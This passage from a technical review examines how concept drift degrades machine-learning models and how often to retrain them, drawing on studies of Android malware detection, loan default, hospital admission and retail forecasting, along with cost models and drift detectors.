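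The loss doesn't depend only on the age of the training data, since the frozen models' F1 was higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018. On another collection, API Graph, the F1 of a LightGBM model trained on apps from 2012 fell from 86% in 2013 to 67% in 2014, then averaged 68% for 2015 to 2018. *McNdroid* (2026), a 12-year benchmark with several kinds of data about each app, also found that long-term change degrades detectors and is hard for adaptation methods to handle.

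Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared frozen and retrained models on 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware. They sorted each family by date, cut it into batches of 50 and trained models to tell one family from another. The frozen model learned from 30 samples of the first batch and 30 of the other family. For retraining, a new model learned from the first 30 samples of every batch and was tested on the next 20. Across 20 pairings of families, the best type of frozen model averaged 84% accuracy, while the retrained models averaged 93% to 97%, depending on their type.

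The frozen and retrained models had equally many training samples, so extra data can't explain the gap. But three features of the design favor retraining:

- Berruz Chungata and colleagues tried up to 100 settings for each model and kept the one with the best accuracy on the test samples. They describe the results as an upper bound, but the advantage isn't equal. A retrained model gets it in every batch, and the frozen model only in the first.
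- The samples of the other family are its oldest 50 in every test. In later batches the two families therefore come from different years, and a retrained model can separate them by anything that changed in Android in the meantime.
- Some dates are wrong. The earliest samples carry dates from January 2005 to February 2008, and the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. Misdated samples sort to the front, where the frozen model gets its training data.

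They also tested schemes that retrain only when a detector signals drift. Compared with retraining at every batch, using a clustering-based detector cut a neural network's retrainings by 58% and lowered its accuracy from 97% to 95%. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) had reported a similar pattern with an earlier version of the method.

Berruz Chungata and colleagues train only on the newest batch, so their results don't show whether keeping old malware would help. Haque and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on new malware became worse at recognizing older kinds, and replaying stored samples reduced the loss. Old samples help mainly if their families are still around, and ten of the 1,380 families in *LAMDA* appear in every year from 2013 to 2024. An expanding window would hold a growing stock of malware that no longer circulates, although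 it might still help a detector recognize techniques that later families reuse.

The newest labels are also the least reliable. Haque and colleagues compared the antivirus verdicts in their source data with current ones. For 40,436 of the 44,383 malicious apps from 2013, more engines raise an alarm now than did originally. Some new malware will therefore be flagged by fewer than four engines at first and get the wrong label or none. Conversely, 5% of the apps from 2017 originally labeled malicious now count as harmless. A detector retrained on last month's apps learns from verdicts that may still change.

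### Lending

The lending study by Rahman and Tabassum compares a frozen model with a three-year rolling window. The data include ten facts about each borrower or loan, and 20% of the loans defaulted. The model used boosted decision trees with the same settings throughout. Rahman and Tabassum also tried two policies that required less retraining. One left the model frozen but corrected its probabilities each year using the previous year's outcomes. The other retrained only when a measure of drift in the inputs was high. It also corrected the probabilities when drift was moderate or high and the model's recent performance was poor. The table shows averages over the nine years from 2010 to 2018, and the calibration gap is the average difference between predicted and actual default rates.

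| Policy | Retrainings | AUC | Squared error | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 0.608 | 0.1468 | 0.035 |
| Frozen, probabilities corrected yearly | 0 | 0.608 | 0.1449 | 0.026 |
| Retrained at thresholds | 1 | 0.641 | 0.1429 | 0.032 |
| Three-year rolling window | 9 | 0.661 | 0.1400 | 0.025 |

Yearly retraining lowered the squared error by 0.0068, or about 5%. Correcting the probabilities alone achieved more than a quarter of that reduction, but it can't improve the ranking of borrowers.

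Retraining once gave about 60% of the AUC gain from retraining nine times. The frozen model was trained on loans made between June 2007 and December 2009, during the financial crisis, so much of the gain may have come from replacing a model trained on an unusual period. By contrast, the default models that Shoeibi and colleagues trained on 2013 loans ranked borrowers no worse three years later. How much retraining seems to help therefore depends a lot on when the original model was trained.

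Rahman and Tabassum chose the threshold policy's thresholds by comparing 69 combinations on the same nine years that they report, an advantage a real lender would not have. They recommend the policy mainly because its performance fluctuated least from year to year. But their measure also counts improvements as fluctuations, and the confidence intervals for the threshold policy (0.026 to 0.069) and the rolling window (0.028 to 0.066) are almost the same.

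Using loan outcomes too early, as described above, probably also overstates the advantage of yearly retraining. The study didn't test an expanding window, so it can't show whether dropping the crisis loans helped.

### Hospitals and clinics

Two studies from Perth, Australia, predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed, using only what a nurse records on arrival. Adding up the patients' probabilities gives a forecast of how many beds the hospital will need that day. Both are simulations on past records, so nobody acted on the predictions and the feedback loops described earlier couldn't arise.

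Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used an expanding window in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They trained one model on 133,814 visits to one hospital in 2016 and 2017, then froze it. They tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023 (455,496 visits in all), alongside models retrained every three or six months on all the data up to that point.

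| | Frozen | Retrained every six months | Retrained every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Squared error | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Daily bed error | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |

The hospital admitted about 62 emergency patients a day, so a bed error of 7.4 is about 12% of daily admissions and 4.0 is about 6%. The bed error was only 0.035 on the 2016–17 data, which is possible only if errors on different days cancel, so the measure mostly captures consistent over- or underprediction. Retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six.

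The study did not control for the amount of training data. By the end of 2023, the model retrained every three months had been trained on more than four times as many visits as the frozen one, which probably explains some of its better ranking.

The retrained models' bed error also grew over the six years. Williams and colleagues suggest that large recent changes may be badly underrepresented when the training set includes all past data, and they call for tests of other window lengths. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major Covid-19 wave. That quarter made up about 4% of the visits in the training set when it was added.

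A shorter window wouldn't obviously have done better, though. The yearly admission rate moved between 28.1% and 32.5% without a trend. Predicting each year's rate from 2018 to 2023 with the average of all earlier years would have missed by 1.7 percentage points on average, and using only the previous year's rate would have missed by 1.8. The previous year's rate would have been closer in 2022 (1.2 points off against 2.0) but much worse in 2023 (4.4 against 2.7). With about 210 visits a day, a two-point miss is about four beds, roughly the retrained models' average error.

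The 2016–17 rate would also have missed by 1.7 points on average, so the overall admission rate doesn't explain why the frozen model did worse. A change in patients' presenting complaints is a more likely cause, since the mix differed strongly from the training data in all but one quarter.

The second study covers 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital from July 2018 to June 2024. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained on the first year of data and simulated the other five years with ten retraining schedules, from weekly to never. The table shows some of these schedules.

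| Retraining | AUC | Daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Weekly and monthly retraining did not differ significantly. The frozen model degraded slowly at first and then quickly. Its bed error was 2.7 in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024, while the weekly model's fell from 2.5 to 1.8. The frozen model's ranking worsened less, with its AUC falling from 0.852 to 0.799.

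Most of the damage was thus to the probabilities, which became too low. The frozen model's predictions needed an average upward shift of 0.32 on the log-odds scale, so the odds of admission were roughly 1.4 times as high as the model's. Regularly correcting the probabilities, as in the lending study, might have removed much of the bed error without retraining. The hospital study varies the retraining interval but not the length of the training window, so it doesn't show whether training on old visits helped.

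An earlier study comes closer to comparing windows, though unintentionally. Susnjak and Maddigan (2023), in *Forecasting patient flows with pandemic induced concept drift using explainable machine learning*, forecast daily arrivals at two urgent care clinics in Auckland, New Zealand, a week ahead. They retrained weekly from January 2017 to July 2022, for a total of 286 cycles. They describe the window as expanding but capped it at five years. Because it started with data from 2014 to 2016, it was a five-year rolling window from 2019 on.

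The study's best method, Voting, combined four kinds of forecasting model. Its inputs were past arrivals, the calendar and outside signals such as the Covid-19 alert level, Google searches for symptoms and pedestrian counts in the city center. The table gives the average error at the larger clinic as a percentage of actual arrivals.

| Forecast | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
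| Voting, all inputs | 8.4 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Voting, no outside signals | 8.4 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| Fixed formula | 10.0 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 14.9 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Last year's arrivals plus 5% | 12.6 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 29.9 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

The last row shows the clinics' own method, not a frozen model. It did badly in 2020 because its forecasts assumed a normal year, and it recovered late because its 2021 forecasts started from lockdown numbers.

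The fixed formula is a more informative comparison. It takes a weighted average of arrivals one week, two weeks, and one, two and three years earlier, and its weights never change. It was worse than the retrained models from 2017 to 2021 but caught up with them in 2022, and at the smaller clinic it beat them, with an error of 13.4% against 14.6%. Much of the recovery after 2020 may have come from fresh inputs rather than retraining, since last week's arrivals already reflect a lockdown. A fair test would need frozen versions of the Voting models with the same inputs.

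Retraining was essential for using the alert level, because it never varied before 2020 and a model frozen in 2019 could not have learned that lockdowns keep patients away. With lockdown days in the training set, the outside signals cut the 2020 error from 13.7% to 11.6%, but they made the forecasts slightly worse in 2022. By then New Zealand had replaced the alert levels with a traffic-light system, which Susnjak and Maddigan had to translate into the old scale, so the input no longer meant the same thing.

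Drift can be slow in hospitals too. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models of deaths in Hong Kong's public hospitals, each trained on one year from 2008 to 2017 and tested on 2018. The AUC was 0.852 with data from 2008, 0.881 with data from 2013 and 0.878 with data from 2017. The last two are too close to show that 2013 was a better year to learn from. Older data lowered the AUC so little that pooling all ten years would probably beat training on any single year, because it would add many more deaths to learn from.

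At the other extreme, *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports models that predict which callers will hang up before anyone answers. Models trained on the oldest phase had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38 on the latest calls, which is worse than guessing, so the old pattern had partly reversed. Models trained on more recent phases reached 0.72 to 0.77. Between the oldest and latest phases, the center had consolidated its staff's skills and adjusted staffing. An expanding window would have mixed two opposing patterns. But adding operational measures to the inputs raised the AUC of one type of model trained on the oldest phase to 0.715. As with the interest rate in the earlier loan example, including a recorded cause of the drift as an input can give much of the benefit of newer data.

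### Speed of drift, amount of data and returning patterns

| Case | Frozen model's training data | Loss after freezing | Return of old patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware (*LAMDA*) | Apps from 2013–14 | Half of malware missed after 2–3 years | Ten families recur every year |
| Loans | Loans from 2007–09 | AUC 0.05 below yearly retraining, on average | Likely, with credit cycles |
| Adult and child emergency visits | 133,814 visits from 2016–17 | Bed error 1.8 times that of retrained models | Admission rate moves up and down |
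| Children's emergency visits | Visits from one year | Bed error six times that of weekly retraining by the fifth year | Seasons return, while admissions rose after 2021 |
| Intensive care | One year of admissions | AUC 0.03 lower after ten years | Little change to reverse |

Fast drift and plentiful data both favor short windows, and malware has both. *LAMDA* contains more than 35,000 malicious apps for most years up to 2022, so a detector trained on one recent year would have plenty of examples of common families, though older data could still help with rare ones. Intensive care has slow drift and few deaths per year, so the theory favors a long window.

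Whether to keep old data is harder to judge in lending and emergency care because past conditions partly return. Training on loans from 2007 to 2009 made the frozen model's predictions worse in the calm years after 2010, but those are the only crisis loans in the data. A three-year window had dropped them all by 2013, and the test ended in 2018 without another crisis, so it couldn't measure how dropping them affects predictions during one. The Auckland clinics have the same problem with lockdowns because their data contain only one cluster of them.

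The gains can't be compared directly. Retraining lowered the squared error by 5% for the loans, 8% at the children's hospital and 12% at the other Perth hospital. But the frozen models had two and a half years, one year and two years of data respectively, and the amount of extra data for the retrained models also varied. The largest gain came at the hospital whose training set kept growing, so it may be partly due to sample size. In the malware study with equal training sets, the retrained models had so many other advantages that the gap of about ten points is an upper limit.

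None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dropping old data. The loan study did not test an expanding window, the study that did had no rolling window for comparison, and the fraud study reports detection scores only for models trained on single periods. Testing all three schemes on the existing Perth or loan records, with equal sample sizes, would be more informative than another benchmark of frozen models.

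## How often to retrain when labels are late and training costs money

At the Perth hospital, retraining every three months worked no better than retraining every six. Retailers face the same choice on a much larger scale, and many refit their sales forecasting models whenever new data arrive. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested whether they need to refit that often.

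### A year of retail forecasts

Zanotti used 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart stores and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. All ten models were *global*, meaning that each was trained on all the series together rather than separately for each product. They ranged from linear regression and decision trees to neural networks designed for forecasting. The random forest and one network, the LSTM, ran only on the weekly data because they needed so much computation. Every refit used an expanding window. The retraining interval ranged from 7 to 364 days for the daily series and from 1 to 52 weeks for the weekly ones. The test lasted a year, so models with the longest interval were never retrained.

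The table shows how much the error changed when Zanotti never retrained instead of retraining every week. The point error is the root mean squared error, scaled by that of a naive forecast. The quantile error measures the accuracy of forecasts of quantiles, such as the level that sales should exceed only 5% of the time, which retailers use to set safety stocks.

| Model | Daily sales, point | Daily sales, quantile | Weekly sales, point | Weekly sales, quantile |
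|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0% | +2% | 0% | +3% |
| Random forest | – | – | −2% | +9% |
| XGBoost | 0% | +4% | −5% | −2% |
| LightGBM | 0% | +2% | +1% | −2% |
| CatBoost | +1% | −4% | −4% | +2% |
| MLP | 0% | +5% | −6% | +5% |
| LSTM | – | – | 0% | +12% |
| TCN | 0% | +4% | 0% | +13% |
| NBEATSx | 0% | +5% | −15% | −12% |
| NHITS | 0% | +4% | −15% | −13% |

Zanotti found that retraining less often reduced point accuracy by less than 5% at worst, and most models lost none. On the weekly data, retraining less often was significantly better than retraining every week. On the daily data, quantile forecasts got worse as models were retrained less often, except for CatBoost, though the differences were insignificant for retraining intervals of up to a month or two.

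Zanotti attributes this to stable demand in both datasets, so the relations a model learned at the start still held a year later. The models also take recent sales as inputs, so a frozen model's forecasts still rise when sales rise, as the fixed formula's forecasts did at the Auckland clinics. The study therefore measures what retraining adds when P(y|x) barely changes. It is not evidence that a fraud or malware model could go a year without retraining, and Zanotti lists the assumption of a stable process as a limitation.

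The quantile forecasts probably got worse because Zanotti built their margins from each model's errors on a validation period before the forecasts. Without refitting, those errors become outdated too. Updating only the margins might fix much of this at a fraction of the cost, but Zanotti didn't test it.

The weekly results are weaker evidence than the daily ones. The LSTM and the TCN are quite different networks, but both had a point error of 1.960 at every retraining interval, so they had probably learned little beyond a nearly constant forecast. Linear regression scored about 7.5 and CatBoost between 5 and 6.4, against about 1.5 for the best network. Models this inaccurate are a poor guide to how fast a good one would lose accuracy without retraining. Stable demand also can't explain why NBEATSx and NHITS had 15% lower errors without retraining than with weekly retraining, since more data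 from an unchanging process should not make forecasts worse.

Zanotti also estimated the computing bill for a retailer of Walmart's size, with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, at $3.50 per hour. For the daily series, the average was about $755,000 with weekly retraining, $380,000 with monthly retraining and $270,000 with no retraining. Retraining monthly instead of weekly cut the bill by about 70% for tree models but only 25% to 38% for neural networks. The bill includes daily forecasting, which costs the same however old the model is.

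Frequent retraining also changes the forecasts for dates a planner has already acted on. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti's companion study, calls the consistency of forecasts for the same date *vertical stability*. It added 4,227 daily series from economics, finance and other fields, and found that forecasts were as stable or more stable with less frequent retraining. This is partly because a frozen model revises a forecast only when its inputs change, while a retrained model also has new parameters. Stability is useful only if accuracy holds up, which it did on the retail data.

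Spiliotis and Petropoulos had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 for local models, which are fit to each series separately. They found that updating exponential smoothing models less often did not harm accuracy. These models forecast from a weighted average of past values, which can include each new sale even if the parameters stay the same, so here too the forecasts adjust without a refit.

### Staleness against the cost of an update

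Zanotti priced the computing but not the forecast errors, and a company needs both to choose an interval. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put them into one formula. Over T periods, the total cost is

$$C = eN\left(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

R is the number of retrainings, and each costs c. N is the number of predictions per period, and each error costs e. $L_t$ is the error rate in period t of the model then in use. The ratio α is the cost of one retraining, expressed as an error rate.

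Suppose a company screens 100,000 payments a month, each mistake costs €5, and each retraining costs €20,000, mostly in staff time for checks. Then eN is €500,000 and α is 0.04. Retraining saves more than it costs if it lowers the error rates of the following months by more than 4 percentage points in total, for example by 1 point for five months.

If the error rate rises by g per month between trainings and each new model resets it, then retraining every k months costs α/k + g(k − 1)/2 per month, in units of eN. The cost is lowest near k = √(2α/g). With g at 0.2 points a month, the best interval is about six months.

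| Months between retrainings | Retraining and extra errors, per month |
|---|---|
| 1 | €20,000 |
| 3 | €7,667 |
| 6 | €5,833 |
| 12 | €7,167 |
| 24 | €12,333 |

The company can miss the best interval by a factor of two in either direction without losing much. If drift were four times as fast, the best interval would be half as long. If g is close to zero, as in Zanotti's data, retraining costs more than it saves. With an expanding window, each refit after a break removes only part of the extra error, so it saves less than the formula assumes.

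Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the most that training on data one period newer can change the loss. If α = 0.04, L = 0.002 and the company will use the model for only five more months (T = 5), the limit is about 0.5, so the company shouldn't retrain at all.

Real drift is rarely this steady, so Regol and colleagues forecast it from past models. Their method, UPF, works as follows:

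1. Train a model on each past period and score it on every later one. The main experiments had about eight such periods.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts each score from the training date, the test date, the time between them and a measure of how far the data have shifted.
3. Use it to predict the error of the current model and of models that don't exist yet, with a probability distribution around each prediction.
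4. Add up the future costs of retraining now and of keeping the old model, and compare the 95th percentiles of the two totals.
5. Retrain if that gives the lower figure, and repeat the calculation next period with the new scores.

They compared UPF with CARA, an earlier cost-aware method by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, and with *drift detectors*, which raise an alarm when new data differ significantly from older data. ADWIN, a widely used detector, compares older and newer parts of a window at many possible split points. As the ideal, they used a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of all future errors. The table shows the results for predicting whether the electricity price in New South Wales will rise or fall.

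| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |

The detector retrained once on average at both prices, because its alarm does not depend on cost. UPF responded to the price, but when retraining was cheap it still retrained less than half as often as the ideal.

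Averaged over a range of prices, UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. CARA was slightly but significantly better on the seventh, flight delays. UPF's margin over the next-best method ranged from 0.1% for fake reviews to 18% for wildlife photos, where there were only three trials. UPF assumes that each period's labels arrive before the next retraining decision. It also can't predict a kind of break that never affected the past models.

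### Scheduled and triggered retraining

Scheduled retraining happens at fixed intervals whether or not anything has changed. Triggered retraining happens only after an alarm, which should save money in quiet periods and allow a faster response after a break. In the malware study by Berruz Chungata and colleagues, triggered retraining avoided more than half of the refits but lowered accuracy by two points.

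How much a drift detector saves depends on what it monitors. A detector that tracks the model's error rate has to wait for labels. Monitoring the inputs avoids that delay, but it misses concept drift that doesn't change the input distribution, and it raises alarms for harmless shifts.

An alarm also doesn't tell the forecaster when there are enough new data to train on. A model fitted too early learns noise, and waiting keeps the outdated model in use. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, propose a test called CALIPER that answers this without training a single trial model. It is meant for streams such as machine sensors, where the state at one moment largely determines the next. After an alarm, CALIPER ignores everything from before it and does the following with each new reading:

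1. Predict the newest reading from the one before it, with a linear regression on all earlier pairs of consecutive readings since the alarm.
2. Weight each pair by $e^{-\theta r}$, where r is its distance from the current state divided by the average distance. With θ = 0 all pairs count equally, and with a large θ only similar states count.
3. Repeat this for several values of θ and keep a running total of the errors for each.
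4. Retrain once the totals never rise as θ increases, provided there are enough similar states.

If similar states lead to similar next states, and the window already contains enough of them, then the nearest cases should predict better than the whole window does. To check that there are enough similar states, CALIPER calculates an *effective sample size* at the largest θ, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which must be at least C(d + 1), where d is the number of variables and C is a constant. For example, if ten of 100 pairs have a weight of 1 and the other ninety have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is 11.9. With five sensors and C = 2, the system would wait, because it needs 12.

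Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with always waiting for 128, 512 or 2,048 readings, on data from human motion, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and simulated chaotic systems. CALIPER was usually best or second best. The best fixed number varied widely. For one neural network, waiting for 512 readings gave the lowest error on the chemical plant and the highest on human motion. CALIPER also usually beat updating the network a little with each new reading. An exception was a transformer on the car data, where the small updates had a mean squared error of 1.87, against 1.95 to 2.07.

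CALIPER discards all data from before an alarm. Old data are often nearly useless after the sudden breaks it targets, but they can still reduce the error after a small break. CALIPER also wouldn't suit loans directly, because one applicant doesn't determine the next.

### Ten days for labels and four weeks for approval

The Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas uses a model to accept or refuse transactions. The bank typically gets the correct label after ten days, and checking and approving a new model takes another four weeks. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues simulated these delays on 1.1 million of the bank's transactions, spanning 5.6 years.

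When a new model goes live, its newest training data are already 38 days old. If the bank retrains every 30 days, the newest data behind its predictions are 53 days old on average. Retraining every 10 days lowers that average to 43 days. Without the delays, the averages would be 15 and 5 days. Tripling the number of retrainings cuts the average age by two thirds in a test that ignores delay, but by only about a fifth at the bank.

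Under steady drift, a label delay doesn't change the best retraining interval, because it adds the same amount to the error on any schedule. After a sudden break, however, retraining can't help until the delay has passed. If the next break comes before then, retraining may never be worth the cost.

The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient of a random forest with different training windows, averaged over several retraining intervals. The coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. A difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 of the bank's transactions.

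| Training window | Bank, no delay | Bank, with delay | Loans, no delay | Loans, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 50,000 cases | 0.5737 | 0.5723 | 0.2726 | 0.2721 |
| Latest 100,000 | 0.5819 | 0.5804 | 0.2735 | 0.2729 |
| Latest 200,000 | 0.5867 | 0.5849 | 0.2741 | 0.2732 |
| Latest 400,000 | 0.5875 | 0.5857 | 0.2732 | 0.2726 |
| All (expanding) | 0.5860 | 0.5841 | 0.2733 | 0.2730 |

With delays, the expanding window scored only 0.0016 below the best window at the bank, a difference of roughly 500 transactions. The shortest window scored 0.0134 below the best, or about 4,000 transactions. A bank that can't tune its window therefore loses far less by keeping all its data than by keeping too little, although Simonetto and colleagues conclude that training on all available data is counterproductive. The delays lowered every score but didn't change which window was best. On the loan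 data, they moved the expanding window from third place to second.

Delays had a larger effect on the choice of policy. Simonetto and colleagues compared fixed schedules with 15 detectors by their scores at a given number of retrainings. The best detector scored 0.5909 without delays, but with delays a different detector was best, at 0.5871. Ignoring delays overstated by up to 40% how well the detectors limit the damage from drift. With delays, fixed schedules were best for up to seven retrainings over the test, and detectors that follow the error rate were best for more than 22. One of these detectors did better with 32 retrainings than the best schedule did with 136.

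Settings tuned for one delay were not always among the best for another, especially a shorter one. Simonetto and colleagues started with the 40 settings that were best at the bank's original approval time. When they doubled that time, 32 were still among the best, but when they halved it, only 9 were. Fixed schedules were one of only three approaches with settings that stayed among the best in both cases. A bank whose approval time changes therefore has a reason to prefer a schedule, even if a well-tuned detector would need fewer retrainings.

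In the same test on electricity prices from New South Wales, no schedule or detector beat the model trained once on the first year when labels took ten days and approval took four weeks. When the total delay was ten days, detectors did best if they triggered at least 12 retrainings. With fewer, the model trained once was still best. The likely reason is that the price pattern changes within weeks, so a new model is already out of date when it goes into use.

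The study also found little reason to search for new model settings at each update, which makes retraining more expensive. At the bank, repeating the search each time gave slightly lower scores than choosing the settings once at the start.

### Retrain, alert or roll back

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that can retrain a model, alert staff, or return to the old model. It retrains only if a detector has flagged drift, labels have arrived for at least 70% of a training window of 2,700 cases, and the model has lost a set amount of accuracy. If drift is flagged but either of the other conditions is not met, the policy alerts staff and keeps the old model. A retrained model handles a fifth of the cases before taking over all of them, and the old one stays in reserve. The policy returns to the old model if the new one does worse or the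 incoming data look corrupted.

These safeguards delay the policy's response to drift. In the test, labels arrive 800 cases late, so the policy cannot retrain until at least 2,690 cases after a drift. The two trial stages also need labels and take another 3,700 cases. On one stream, the drift reversed every 2,253 cases, so the policy could never finish adapting before the next reversal.

Sadeghian and colleagues compared retraining policies on 13 streams, eight real and five made by adding drift or faults to real ones. They scored each policy by its correct predictions minus its costs, and measured the cost of a retraining in wrong predictions. When a retraining cost as much as one wrong prediction, the simple policies did best. Retraining every 2,700 cases was best on seven streams, and retraining at every alarm was best on five. On the last stream, poker hands, which has almost no drift,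 never retraining tied for first.

At higher prices, the three-response policy beat never retraining, scheduled retraining and triggered retraining all at once on four streams. On forest cover types, for example, it won if a retraining cost as much as 146 to 1,706 errors. Below that range, it was better to retrain more often, and above it, to do nothing. The four streams come from only two original datasets, so the result is narrower than it looks. On four other streams the policy did not win at any price:

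- In the flight-delay data, the labels are noisy, and the prices at which the policy beat triggered retraining were so high that never retraining was better still.
- In one set of insect sensor data, change is gradual, and triggered retraining was always better.
- In the weather data, never retraining was always better.
- In the poker data, there was nothing to adapt to.

On the remaining five, the answer varied with the random choice of which cases the new model handled during its trial.

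Removing the trial stage improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams when each retraining counted as one error. The policy was nearly 5 points less accurate than retraining at every alarm on the stream built to test recovery from faulty training data, where going back to the old model was supposed to help most. It did avoid needless updates. On a stream with one sudden drift, it retrained twice on average before the drift, compared with 17 times for the triggered policy.

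Sadeghian and colleagues also tested a cost rule, which retrains after an alarm only if the accuracy lost, multiplied by the expected number of cases until the next alarm, exceeds the cost of retraining. If the model has lost 5 points of accuracy and the next alarm is expected in 4,000 cases, the rule retrains if the cost is less than 200 errors. At costs of up to ten errors, it beat the three-response policy on 10 of the 13 streams. At a cost of 1,000 errors, it almost stopped retraining on the forest data, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. The rule probably uses too short a horizon, because an outdated model keeps making errors after the next alarm.

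### The window inside the detector

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) point out in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detectors also depend on a choice of window, because a detector usually compares two stretches of past data and its result depends on where it splits them. Suppose the average of a variable rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. A detector that splits the 100 steps in half compares averages of 2.5 and 7.5. If it splits them at step 90, it compares 4.5 and 9.5. Both splits give a difference of 5 when the true change is 10, and neither gets both the old and the new level right.

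They also argue that nobody can check most alarms on real data, because the true dates of drift are unknown. Better accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove that the alarm was correct, since retraining on newer data may have helped anyway. In earlier benchmarks, detectors that raised more alarms tended to do better, up to a point, as one would expect if they acted mainly as an irregular retraining schedule.

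Gower-Winter and colleagues then compared many methods on 11 real or partly real data streams. Three were random forests that differed only in their training data: one was never retrained, one was retrained at intervals on only the newest batch, and one was retrained at the same intervals on all the data so far. The table gives the average accuracy over the 11 streams for these three and some of the other methods. A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that learns from one case at a time, and an adaptive random forest replaces individual trees when a detector signals drift.

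| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest, frozen | 59.7% |
| Random forest, newest batch only | 76.8% |
| Random forest, expanding window | 78.4% |
| Hoeffding tree, no detector | 66.7% |
| Hoeffding tree, restarted by the best detector | 71.5% |
| Adaptive random forest, updated after every case | 79.9% |
| Adaptive random forest, updated at the same intervals as the others | 74.5% |

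Adding the best detector to a single tree gained about 5 points, while replacing the tree with a random forest that retrained on an expanding window without a detector gained almost 12. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it detects drift. The adaptive forest's lead also disappeared once it had to update at the same intervals as the others. In Sadeghian and colleagues' flight-delay data, replacing a tree with a naive Bayes classifier similarly raised accuracy from 54.3% to 58.3% under the same retraining policy.

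The three random forests also provide the comparison that the field studies lacked. The expanding window beat the frozen model on all 11 streams and the newest-batch model on eight. It lost to the newest-batch model by 3 to 7 points on electricity prices and two streams of insect data. The comparison somewhat favored the expanding window, however, because the newest batch was only 50 cases on most streams, which is very little for a random forest, and the frozen model was trained on about as few. A rolling window of several thousand cases might have beaten both.

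On some of these streams, a model can also score well without adapting to drift. On electricity prices, predicting that the latest label will repeat is right 84.8% of the time, more often than any of the three random forests. A model that retrains every few cases can learn this repetition, which will look like successful adaptation in a short test with immediate labels. Relying on repetition no longer works when labels arrive ten days late.
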